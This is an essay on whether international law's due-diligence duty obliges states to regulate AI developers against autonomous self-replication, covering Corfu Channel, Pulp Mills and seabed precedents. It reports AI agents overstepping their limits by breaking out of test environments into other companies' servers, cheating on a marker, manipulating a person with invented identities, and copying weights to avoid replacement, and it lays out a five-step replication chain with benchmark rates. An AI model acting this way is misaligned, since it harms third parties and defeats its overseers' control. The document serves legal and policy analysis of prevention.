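# Regulatory measures that would satisfy a state's duty to prevent autonomous AI replication

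## The duty to prevent and what autonomous replication is

International law requires each state to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not seriously harm other states. Courts have developed this duty to prevent mostly in disputes about mines, smelters, rivers and, lately, the climate. Autonomous replication is a newer hazard in which an AI system obtains computing power, copies itself onto it and keeps the copy running without authorisation. Such copies could run in several countries at once, beyond the control of the company that built the original, so one government's carelessness could harm other countries.

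No treaty or judgment yet lists the measures a state must take against AI replication. Working out what a government must do therefore means applying general rules, made for other dangers, to the way replication would unfold.

### Responsibility for failing to take care

Under the draft rules on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, produced in 2001, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Attributable conduct is roughly what ministries, regulators, police and courts do, plus what others do on the government's instructions or under its control. The conduct of a private AI company is normally not attributable to the state, and neither are the actions of its software. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article on AI systems that act with little supervision,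 notes that these systems' actions are not directly attributable to a state.

However, the Commission's commentary treats a failure to act as no different in principle from an act, and gives the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran as an example. The International Court of Justice held Iran responsible in that case because its authorities had not taken steps that the situation plainly called for. The court applied similar reasoning to private business in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. A state may commit a wrongful act by failing to regulate a company's emissions, even though the emissions themselves are not the state's wrongful act. If the same reasoning applies to AI, the state's wrongful act would be its failure to make or enforce a rule, not the AI's copying of itself.

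Due diligence is the standard of reasonable care a state must take to prevent harm by actors under its jurisdiction or control. It is usually part of an obligation of conduct, which is a duty to make adequate efforts. A state breaches that duty by taking too little care, and a bad outcome alone is not a breach. In the words the court repeated in the climate opinion, states must "employ all means reasonably available to them", but they need not guarantee success. A landlord who lets a basement to a furniture workshop has a similar duty. If a fire she did not start spreads next door, the neighbours' case against her depends on whether she had the wiring inspected, kept the alarms working and acted when other tenants smelled smoke.

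Much of the later reasoning goes back to the Corfu Channel case. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, a strait that the British navy had swept two years before and regarded as safe. Forty-five officers and sailors died, according to the International Court of Justice's summary. Nobody could prove who had laid the mines. Albania had no navy to lay them with, and the evidence against Yugoslavia did not convince the judges. The court's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* nevertheless held Albania responsible.

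The judges concluded from the evidence that Albania must have known about the mines, though they refused to assume this merely because it controlled the waters. Albania had been watching the strait closely, and experts whom the court sent to the coast found that lookouts could see and hear a small, blacked-out motor ship on a moonless night. Laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours, and the nearest mine was some 500 metres from the shore. On the day itself, a lookout post reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, but no one warned them. The court based Albania's duty partly on every state's obligation not to "allow knowingly its territory to be used" in ways that are "contrary to the rights of other States".

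Two features of the case suit AI replication well. The victims did not have to identify the perpetrator, which matters when the perpetrator may be software of uncertain origin. The duty Albania failed to meet was also modest, since it only had to pass on a warning.

The word "knowingly" could give governments a reason not to look, since Albania lost partly because it had watched so closely. The judgment limits this incentive, because a state that has to explain an unlawful act on its territory cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. *Handle with Care* (Coco and Dias, 2024), a study of due diligence and AI, goes further. It argues that the duty applies even if the state only should have known, and that a state must also acquire the minimum machinery of government it needs to act.

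Coco and Dias add a second general rule, the no-harm principle, under which a risk of significant harm across a border can trigger the duty even if nobody knows of a particular wrongful act. They apply both rules to AI, but not everyone would fully agree. The International Law Commission's articles on prevention cover only physical uses of territory with physical effects abroad, the 2025 opinion concerned the environment, and a file crossing a border is not much like pollution. Coco and Dias answer that the no-harm principle grew out of disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, well before any environmental cases. This is a fair account of the rule's origins, but it does not show that states today accept the rule for software. Just Security is more cautious, saying only that international law "arguably" obliges states to exercise care over AI agents on their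 territory.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) reach a similar conclusion on different grounds. They argue that states must regulate AI that could threaten human survival, because of the state's human rights duty to protect life and the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to put off measures against grave or irreversible harm. But they concede that no specific legal framework for this exists. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty in the field, does not specifically address the threat to human survival.

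The Corfu Channel rule seems the strongest legal basis of these because it does not depend on environmental harm or human extinction, but it fits some kinds of replication better than others. A system that breaks into computers abroad plausibly violates the rights of the state where those computers are located, but a copy that runs on a foreign server it pays for, and does nothing else, may not violate anyone's rights.

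### How an AI system would copy itself

An AI model is stored as a set of files. Its weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time.

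Researchers define replication in slightly different ways. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on AI risk tests, defines it as an AI agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines "without human supervision". For legal purposes, authorization is a better test than supervision. In one of the report's scenarios, agents have to balance a changing load of requests across machines, and an operator might willingly let a system start extra copies for that unsupervised. Governments should worry about copies made without permission from anyone entitled to give it.

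RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests, sorts the skills an AI needs to replicate autonomously into obtaining resources, extracting weights, deploying them on hardware and persisting (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). Public measures are easier to think about if "resources" is split into money and machines, which gives five successive steps.

The system has to get hold of the weights. If it runs on a closed model, it must get its own files past the developer's security and off the developer's servers. With an open-weight model, this step takes almost no effort. In a few of the experiments by Air and colleagues, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, without anyone suggesting it.

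An agent may then need money or accounts, since renting a server requires a means of payment and a customer identity. It might earn or steal these, or borrow them from an unsuspecting user.

The system can get hardware by renting it or by breaking into somebody else's machine. Renting leaves a company with a record of a customer. A break-in involves no customer and no bill, so the system can skip the previous step. Air and colleagues studied break-ins. Their agent had to find a flaw in a web application, extract login details and take control of the server behind it. The difference matters to regulators because identity checks on customers don't prevent break-ins.

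A working copy of a model needs its weights and software to run them. To act on the world, it also needs its harness (the program that lets a model issue commands on a computer) and instructions to work from. Air and colleagues therefore counted a replication as successful only when the new copy answered requests. Their stricter test was whether the copy could then attack another machine and install a further copy there.

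The last step is persisting after discovery. Someone may notice odd traffic and shut down one machine, but this achieves little if other copies keep running elsewhere. Defenders have to disable every copy, and they may not know how many there are.

Air and colleagues measured only whether a system could do all this, not whether it would try. A person might also launch a self-copying system on purpose and then lose track of it. Whether a person or the system starts the copying matters less to the duty to prevent than it may seem. Coco and Dias hold that states must guard against AI-generated harm regardless of who causes it.

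### Escapes, malware and stolen models

A model that breaks out of a test environment has not yet replicated. Air and colleagues mention that Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, exploited real software flaws and got out of its sandbox (a sealed-off space for testing) without transferring any weights. As long as such a model still runs on its developer's hardware, the developer can end the episode by switching it off. Once the model has replicated, the developer no longer has that option. An escape can be the first step in replication, so containment rules are relevant to both.

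A conventional computer worm also copies itself, but it only repeats the attacks its author wrote into it, so defenders can stop it by closing those particular holes. An AI-driven worm can work out a new attack for each machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers released such a worm into an isolated network. The paper calls single attacks fragile but the worm resilient, because surviving copies kept returning to difficult targets until an attack worked.

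A replicating AI system is much larger than an ordinary worm because it has to carry a whole model with it, and it has to find a machine that can run that model. The smaller open-weight models that Air and colleagues tested each needed a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the largest needed two. Few home or office computers have such processors, so a government that oversees data centres covers many of the places where a copy could run. This advantage will shrink if small models keep getting more capable.

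A person who copies a model, by theft or by lawful download, decides where it runs. A court can order that person to stop, and the police can seize the machine. If a system replicates autonomously, there may be nobody to receive the order. Both cases begin with copying the weights, and the same security measures protect the weights against a thief and against the model itself.

### Where a government could step in

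Each step depends on something that a public authority could regulate, and rented hardware is the clearest example. Luo (2026) argues that cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power over the internet, can identify customers, preserve records, monitor certain uses and restrict access. Regulating these companies is one way for the state to exercise the care it owes. Luo does not claim that the companies themselves owe a general duty under international law.

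| Step | What the system must do | Public measures that could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Get hold of the weights | Extract the files from the developer, or download a published model | Licensing of frontier training, with security conditions; containment requirements |
| Obtain money or accounts | Acquire funds and an identity that a provider accepts | Know-your-customer rules (duties to verify customers and watch for suspicious use) |
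| Rent or seize hardware | Become a customer, or break into a machine | Know-your-customer rules for rented machines; incident reporting for seized ones |
| Install a working copy | Transfer the files, start the software, connect the harness | Containment requirements; monitoring by cloud providers |
| Persist after discovery | Keep some copies running while people shut others down | Shutdown requirements; incident reporting; regulators with power to inspect and order disconnection |

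Some rows are more promising than others. The measures in the first row apply before any copy exists, but they stop working once a developer releases the weights, because no licence condition can recall published weights. The measures are weakest for seized hardware, because the owner may not know about the seizure and so would not report it.

The steps can also happen in different countries. In one experiment, Air and colleagues rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and had a model copy itself from each to the next. In a real case like this, the state where the developer is based could act on the first row of the table, but the other states could act only on the later rows.

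## Evidence that makes the risk foreseeable

A state breaches its duty of due diligence only if it knew or should have known of the danger. Until mid-2026, governments had little evidence beyond laboratory tests on whether AI systems could replicate. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's computers. Several competitors later reported break-ins of their own.

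### Laboratory tests

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran some of the first replication tests, in 2024 and 2025. Air and colleagues report that in the later work, by Pan and colleagues, a fairly small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, made a working copy of itself in 70% of attempts. The task was easy because the researchers had already given the model access to the machine that would receive the copy.

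The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, produced RepliBench, a set of 20 families of small, separate tasks. When given ten tries at each task, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 families. Allowing ten tries is generous but sensible for this hazard, since a system that fails nine times may be free to try again. The models the institute tested did well at obtaining computing power and less consistently at the other tasks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment commissioned by governments. The success rates the institute measured on replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though it saw no model attempt replication spontaneously.

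In more than 1,000 runs published in May 2026, Air and colleagues required models to break into a machine and then install themselves there, which neither of the other two studies did. No human helped the agents, but the servers were easy targets because each had one known type of flaw and no additional defences.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
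| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (open-weight) | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
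| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (open-weight) | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed the largest Qwen model instead. Their scores therefore measure how well they can install a model on a hacked machine, but not whether they could first steal their own weights. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in only 15% of all its runs because it refused to take part in more than half of them.

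Even so, the trend is steep. Claude Opus 4.6 came nine months after Opus 4, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since built stronger models.

Breaking into the target was easier than copying the model to it. The largest Qwen model took full control of the target in 64% of the runs it did not refuse, but the helper agent it started to do the copying found the model files in only 26%. When the researchers started from a copy made in an earlier run, the same model reached a second machine in only 9% of attempts and a third in 6%. In the single run across four countries, Qwen3.6-27B made three successive copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then switched it off.

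These experiments left out two of the five steps in the chain. No agent had to obtain money or an account, and nobody tried to track down the copies. The agents had also been told to replicate. Air and colleagues cite some evidence that models will replicate without a direct order, but only under pressure. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that over half the models they tested tried to replicate when a simulated workload strained the system they were running, and Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced.

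Experts have assessed the risk more cautiously than one might expect from the raw numbers. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that loss of control would require a model to combine several abilities over long periods in the real world, which systems could not do at the time. It added that these abilities were improving and that nobody knew how long they would fall short. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, still rates the evidence on replication as speculative and conflicting, based on Pan and colleagues and RepliBench. The May experiments answer part of the reviewers' doubt, because in them one system carried out the break-in and the copying in sequence. The rest of the doubt remains, because no one has shown replication continuing against realistic obstacles, such as having to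 pay for resources or avoid detection.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The trouble at OpenAI began in training, weeks before the break-in. Some of its agents had no internet access and could reach only an internal service for downloading software packages. On 12 May, one of them left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the service. An OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the internet access at around that time, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

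OpenAI had two more chances to intervene. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test and using the message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the software service, and responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control over it. They repaired the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders of the 4 July response did not understand what the message board was or why it mattered.

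ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit flaws in 898 pieces of software. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and some were probably impossible. OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. On 8 July, agents stuck on the hard tasks set up a new message board.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study what happened next. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were all supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them used the message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

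The agents had already found a way to cheat to get the right answers, but reasoned that the automated marker would also check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the marking. OpenAI's marker did not check their method, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway, while a few withdrew.

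Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and keys, read a limited amount of private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. It announced the intrusion three days later and reported it to the police, still without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found out only after a separate alert on 19 July, when agents had gained administrator control of one of its own research clusters. It made the connection to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

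OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It already had software that monitors agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, examined a period that the company had chosen (26 June to 13 July), could not run the model chiefly responsible, and had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that the company responsible decided who investigated and what they saw. These are good reasons to be careful about the details of the agents' reasoning during the incident, but they cast less doubt on the basic event, which Hugging Face detected and described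 before OpenAI admitted to it.

### Similar incidents elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records. It found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet. One model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Another recognised this in all four of its runs and continued, taking login details and reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data.

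Meta's case also came from a test by Irregular. A configuration error gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in another company's service (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during an Irregular test in May, according to a news report that Willison (2026) quotes. Because Irregular ran all these tests, the cases are weaker evidence of an industry-wide problem than the number of well-known companies involved suggests.

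The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions during a hacking test for which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. In one case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code.

Anthropic disclosed in April that its Mythos Preview model had escaped a test sandbox. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) notes that researchers had told the model to try, so the escape shows ability but not inclination. However, the model went beyond its instructions by publishing details of what it had done.

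### No sign of free-running copies

These incidents show that containment failed at leading companies, sometimes through carelessness and sometimes because agents found previously unknown flaws. They do not show autonomous replication. OpenAI launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it could stop them. A self-sustaining population of copies would have kept running, but Wijk and colleagues found that the attack faded on 12 July as large numbers of agents reached the end of their runs. They could not explain why so many runs ended at once.

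OpenAI's list of what the agents took includes credentials, data and code, but no model weights. The agents did install a small program on Hugging Face's servers that fetched and carried out their commands, but it could do nothing significant without an agent directing it. Anthropic explicitly states that, in its own cases, Claude neither copied itself out nor deliberately tried to escape.

One of Anthropic's incidents still provides some evidence about the steps that laboratory tests left out. Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to open an account on a public software site. It tried several ways to raise money for a phone number, and all of them failed. This delayed the model but did not stop it from getting an account, because it then found a free email provider.

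The Hugging Face agents also left behind keys and code that other agents could use. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found them and used them to regain administrator control. No model had copied itself, but later agents could continue what earlier ones had started. OpenAI had reported all work with the responsible family of models shut down by 23 July, but found another version still running on 29 July. That version was on the company's own machines, which it had every legal right to switch off, and copies on strangers' machines would be much harder to find.

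### Did hype distort the lesson?

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argues that regulators drew the wrong conclusion from OpenAI's announcement. She says the company presented a failure of its own controls as proof of its models' power, so that "the apology doubles as an advertisement", and that warnings about runaway machines then repeat the sales pitch. The day after the disclosure, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down.

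In Klonick's view, this addresses the problem as OpenAI framed it rather than the one the incident revealed, which was that a company had turned off safeguards, set up its containment badly and exposed an outsider to harm with no external oversight. Klonick would prefer mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of containment, liability for harm to third parties and security standards for internal tests. The choice matters because regulations are hard to undo. For example, websites still show cookie notices that few people find useful.

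Klonick wrote in July, and the fuller reports of late August support about half of this account. The decision to let the test run on 27 June looks like the ordinary corner-cutting Klonick describes. But the claim that "someone left the door open" fits the Anthropic and Meta cases better than OpenAI's, where agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a restricted service. Even in OpenAI's case, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf says in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) that an environment connected to such a service was never truly sealed. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) agrees that OpenAI turned a security failure into publicity, but argues that the implications are real and go well beyond one company.

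Klonick's criticism concerns which rules to adopt and does not excuse governments that adopt none. If anything, it weakens their legal position, because a government can hardly claim that it never expected a company to cut corners, whereas it might plausibly claim that it could not have predicted a machine of unprecedented cunning.

### What a government could foresee after July 2026

From late July 2026, a government with a frontier developer on its territory would struggle to argue that a serious containment failure was unforeseeable, because OpenAI had publicly announced one. By early August, the OECD's public incident monitor included *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), although the entry is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view. Britain had even better information, since its own institute had measured replication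 skills and observed an agent misbehaving. By September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

Replication is a further step, but probably a foreseeable one. Anyone could read in May that models can install themselves on poorly defended servers, and in July that agents had got out of a leading company's sandbox and into someone else's servers. A government could realise from these separate findings that the two might occur together, so it couldn't defend itself by saying that autonomous replication had never happened before.

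The argument is much weaker for the period before July 2026, when a government could point to the international report's judgement that integrated loss of control was beyond existing systems. A state should now expect escapes and break-ins, and should take seriously the possibility of a few unauthorised copies. It could reasonably give less weight to a large, self-funding population of copies that survives attempts to remove it, which remains a conjecture. The Hugging Face case also did not show one state's carelessness harming another, since both companies are based in the United States. That seems to be mostly luck, because the agents chose their target for what it might hold, not for its location.

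Companies often know about problems before governments do, or could if they looked. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in late May. Anthropic's first break-in happened in April and Google's in May, and both came to light months later. Of the three organisations that Claude broke into, the two that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. A company's knowledge does not automatically count as the state's, so a government could honestly say that it was unaware of all this in June. That would be harder to say next time, because a government that relies on voluntary announcements now has good reason to expect them to come late.

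## How international law judges whether prevention was reasonable

No court has yet ruled on how much a government must do once it can foresee that AI systems may escape and copy themselves. The best guidance comes from a dispute over a pulp mill, an advisory opinion on deep-sea mining and a set of draft rules on hazardous activities. Together they provide a fairly detailed test, although it is less certain that the test applies to software.

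### Rules, and vigilance in enforcing them

In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina complained about a large mill that Uruguay had allowed the Finnish company Botnia to build at Fray Bentos, on the river between the two countries. A 1975 treaty obliged both countries to protect the river from pollution. The International Court of Justice (2010) held that this duty required due diligence. A state must adopt appropriate rules and show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", for example by monitoring private operators. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), the advisory opinion on deep-sea mining, repeats this passage.

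Uruguay won the argument about pollution, although the court found that it should have informed Argentina of its plans earlier. Argentina had wanted the mill to have a third stage of waste-water treatment and an empty basin to catch spills. Uruguay replied that a third stage was feasible but would use more energy and chemicals and produce more sludge. The court held that due diligence requires careful consideration of the technology a plant will use. It compared the mill with a European Commission document on the best available techniques for making pulp, which both countries treated as the industry standard, rather than trying to settle the engineering itself. It found no evidence that the mill fell short of that standard.

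On 9 January 2008, the mill's waste water contained 13 milligrams per litre of chlorinated and similar pollutants, more than twice the permitted 6. The court did not find a breach, because it had no convincing evidence that the problem was lasting rather than isolated.

A government could use the same reasoning if one model escaped from one company despite a well-run inspection regime. That argument would be much weaker for a record like OpenAI's in 2026, since a regulator watching the company would have seen the problem persist. The comparison with a river is also limited, because pollution dilutes once the discharge stops, while a model that copies itself out on a single day could still be running months later. This is a reason to expect more care before the first failure, which may be impossible to correct afterwards.

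Proof would also be harder than in Pulp Mills, where Argentina objected that Uruguay controlled most of the evidence. The judges were not persuaded, because Argentina had collected plenty of its own data and could see Uruguay's. A country whose servers an AI system has attacked cannot collect data inside a foreign company's test environment. As Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, the court also refused to let a precautionary approach reverse the burden of proof, so the injured state cannot simply demand that the other government prove its innocence. It would probably have to ask judges to draw inferences from circumstantial evidence, as the court did in the Corfu Channel case.

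The court was stricter about assessing risks in advance. It held that a state planning works that might affect the river would not have exercised due diligence if it skipped an environmental impact assessment. The American Society of International Law notes that the judgment recognised such assessments as an obligation under general international law in these situations. The court let each state decide what its assessments must contain.

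For AI, the equivalent would be an assessment of what a model could do if it escaped. Coco and Dias want such assessments to cover a system from conception to deployment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so an assessment required only before a product's release could have missed the danger.

### A standard that rises with risk and knowledge

Companies can mine the seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors them. The International Seabed Authority, which oversees this mining, asked what a sponsoring state must do to keep its company within the rules. In its deep-sea mining opinion, the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber answered that the state has an obligation of conduct, which means it must make its best possible efforts.

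The chamber explained that it would be unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by a private company, but also unsatisfactory to excuse the state entirely because the company's conduct is not its own. The law therefore requires due diligence, a standard between the two. The same reasoning applies to a government whose AI developers are private companies.

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea declined to define the standard precisely because it varies, with riskier activities calling for more care. Looking for minerals is generally less risky than exploring a deposit in detail, which is less risky than mining it. By the same reasoning, a state would owe little care if its companies run small, well-understood models, and much more if they train frontier models or test the models' hacking skills with safeguards switched off.

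The standard also changes over time, because new scientific or technological knowledge can make earlier precautions inadequate. For example, an earlier set of Seabed Authority regulations called for contractors to use the best available technology, while a later set, for a different type of mineral, required "best environmental practices". The chamber suggested reading the older rules in light of the newer ones. By analogy, a government could not defend its AI rules in 2027 by showing that they were sensible in 2024.

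According to the chamber, due diligence also applies where scientific evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks", and a state that disregards those risks has failed to exercise it. The evidence on autonomous replication fits this description fairly well, since nobody has yet shown copies surviving against real resistance. Under the chamber's approach, the duty still applies despite this gap, though the gap may affect which measures are proportionate.

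The opinion is a limited guide here because it is advisory and interprets a treaty under which no company can start work without a sponsor, a requirement AI developers do not face. Still, later opinions have moved in the same direction. The tribunal in 2024 and the International Court of Justice in 2025 both described the standard of care for climate change as stringent.

### What counts as an appropriate measure

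The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) cover hazardous activities in general, not just those affecting one river or the seabed. They do not bind states as a treaty would. The United Nations web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. Pemmaraju (2023) recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly took note of them. Courts still find them useful, and the seabed chamber relied on the commentary to Article 3.

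Article 3 requires a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across its borders, or at least to minimise the risk. Whether a measure is appropriate depends on how severe and likely the harm is, whether the state could foresee it, what techniques are available and what they cost, what standards others accept, and what the state is capable of.

International law considers the severity of a possible harm together with its likelihood. The International Law Commission's (2001) account of Article 2 describes a range of risks, from a high probability of significant harm to a low probability of disastrous harm. A very low probability of significant harm falls outside this range. "Significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious. Autonomous replication could qualify at either end of the range. A few unauthorised copies that break into foreign companies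 are fairly likely to do significant harm, while a large population of copies that nobody can remove is speculative but might be disastrous.

The Commission measures foreseeability by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, not by what the people running the activity believed. It also gives the state a continuing duty to find out which activities are dangerous. An activity can become dangerous after it starts, as when an earthquake weakens a safe reservoir or new research reveals a flaw in its materials. A court could therefore ask what a government had done to learn of things like the agents' message board at OpenAI.

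Available techniques and accepted standards are harder to apply to AI than they were to the mill. In Pulp Mills, both governments trusted the European Commission's document. There is no AI containment standard that both sides in a dispute could be relied on to accept. Judges might therefore look at what leading companies do, which could produce a very low standard. If common practice settled the matter, a government could defend lax rules by pointing to the break-ins of 2026 and arguing that everyone's sandboxes leaked.

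An arbitration from 1872 suggests that common practice does not determine whether a state's prevention was reasonable. During the American Civil War, British shipbuilders supplied the Confederacy with warships, including the Alabama, although Britain was neutral. The United States claimed compensation. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily use in their domestic affairs, but the tribunal preferred the more demanding American definition, under which care must be proportionate to what is at stake. It also criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's duty to amend its laws when they are insufficient. By the same reasoning, a government might fail in its duty if it did not give its regulator the legal power to enter AI laboratories.

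After pollution from a Sandoz chemical plant reached the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland accepted responsibility, acknowledging to Germany that it had not taken due care to prevent the accident through adequate regulation of its pharmaceutical industry.

Cost is relevant, but lawyers disagree about how. The 1992 Rio Declaration, the best-known statement of the precautionary principle, refers only to "cost-effective" measures. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that regulating AI for existential risk would sacrifice certain benefits to avoid a danger on which there is no consensus. Druzin and colleagues reply that cost-effectiveness requires a government to choose the cheapest way of reducing a risk, not to prove that the expected benefits exceed the costs. They add that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes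 whose probability nobody can estimate.

This is a good answer for the worst cases, but it doesn't justify every measure against every copy. If the main harm from replication turns out to be stolen computing time, the ordinary weighing of costs and benefits matters much more.

Capacity affects how much a state must do. The Commission uses the standard of "a good Government", with enough law, money and administration to supervise dangerous activities. It expects more from rich states with developed institutions, but minimum vigilance from every state. The seabed chamber was less willing to relax the rules for poorer sponsoring states. These differences hardly matter for a country with a frontier developer, because it will struggle to claim that it cannot afford a competent regulator.

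### Does the duty cover software?

All this assumes that the duty to prevent harm covers AI. Article 1 of the Commission's articles is an obstacle because it limits them to activities that risk causing harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission included this limit to keep the subject manageable by excluding harm from monetary, social and economic policies. It was not thinking about software, but the wording may exclude much of that too.

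The International Law Commission uses a weapons depot to illustrate the limit of its articles. The articles cover the danger that the depot will explode, because that danger comes from the explosive properties of what is stored there. But storing weapons does not in itself mean that anyone will use them in a war, so the articles do not cover that danger.

An AI system's unintended escape looks more like the exploding depot than the war. But the harm comes from what the software does, and is only loosely connected to the physical properties of the data centre. The articles might apply if a copy foreseeably shut down a foreign power grid. They probably do not apply if it steals passwords or computing power, which is closer to what happened in 2026.

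Coco and Dias argue that the customary no-harm principle is wider than the Commission's articles, and that states have recognised some non-physical harm. Their examples include lost revenue after a boundary decision, anxiety about possible nuclear damage and the cost of moving a population. They also cite treaties, such as a 1936 convention against broadcasts that incite war. These examples show that harm need not always be physical, but they are rather weak support for a general duty to regulate computer programs, because a treaty on broadcasting binds only its parties and anxiety about nuclear damage still arises from a physical hazard.

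The Corfu Channel rule does not require physical harm, but states have argued over how it applies online without reaching agreement. The best-known expert study is the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), which a group of international lawyers wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. They accepted that due diligence applies in cyberspace, and that a state must take feasible steps to end an operation from its territory that violates another state's rights with serious consequences. They rejected a duty to take general preventive measures or to monitor networks, reasoning in part that a state cannot "knowingly" allow an attack that nobody has yet planned.

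Some governments doubt even the narrower duty. In 2015, a United Nations group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but presented this as a voluntary norm. In 2021, the United States said it had not found the state practice needed to support a general obligation of due diligence, and Britain doubted that a specific rule for cyberspace yet existed. Coco and Dias, however, cite Finland, France and the Netherlands, which have all called cyber due diligence an obligation. The American position is a serious difficulty because customary law depends on what states do and accept as law, and because several of the developers that most need regulating are in the United States.

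The Tallinn experts' objection to requiring prevention seems weaker for AI developers than for the internet as a whole. They were considering attacks that anyone might launch from any computer, which a government could detect in advance only by monitoring enormous amounts of traffic. Frontier models come from a few known companies with large data centres, and inspecting them is closer to inspecting a pulp mill than to monitoring a network. The objection is stronger against measures that would make cloud providers watch many ordinary customers to catch one unusual one.

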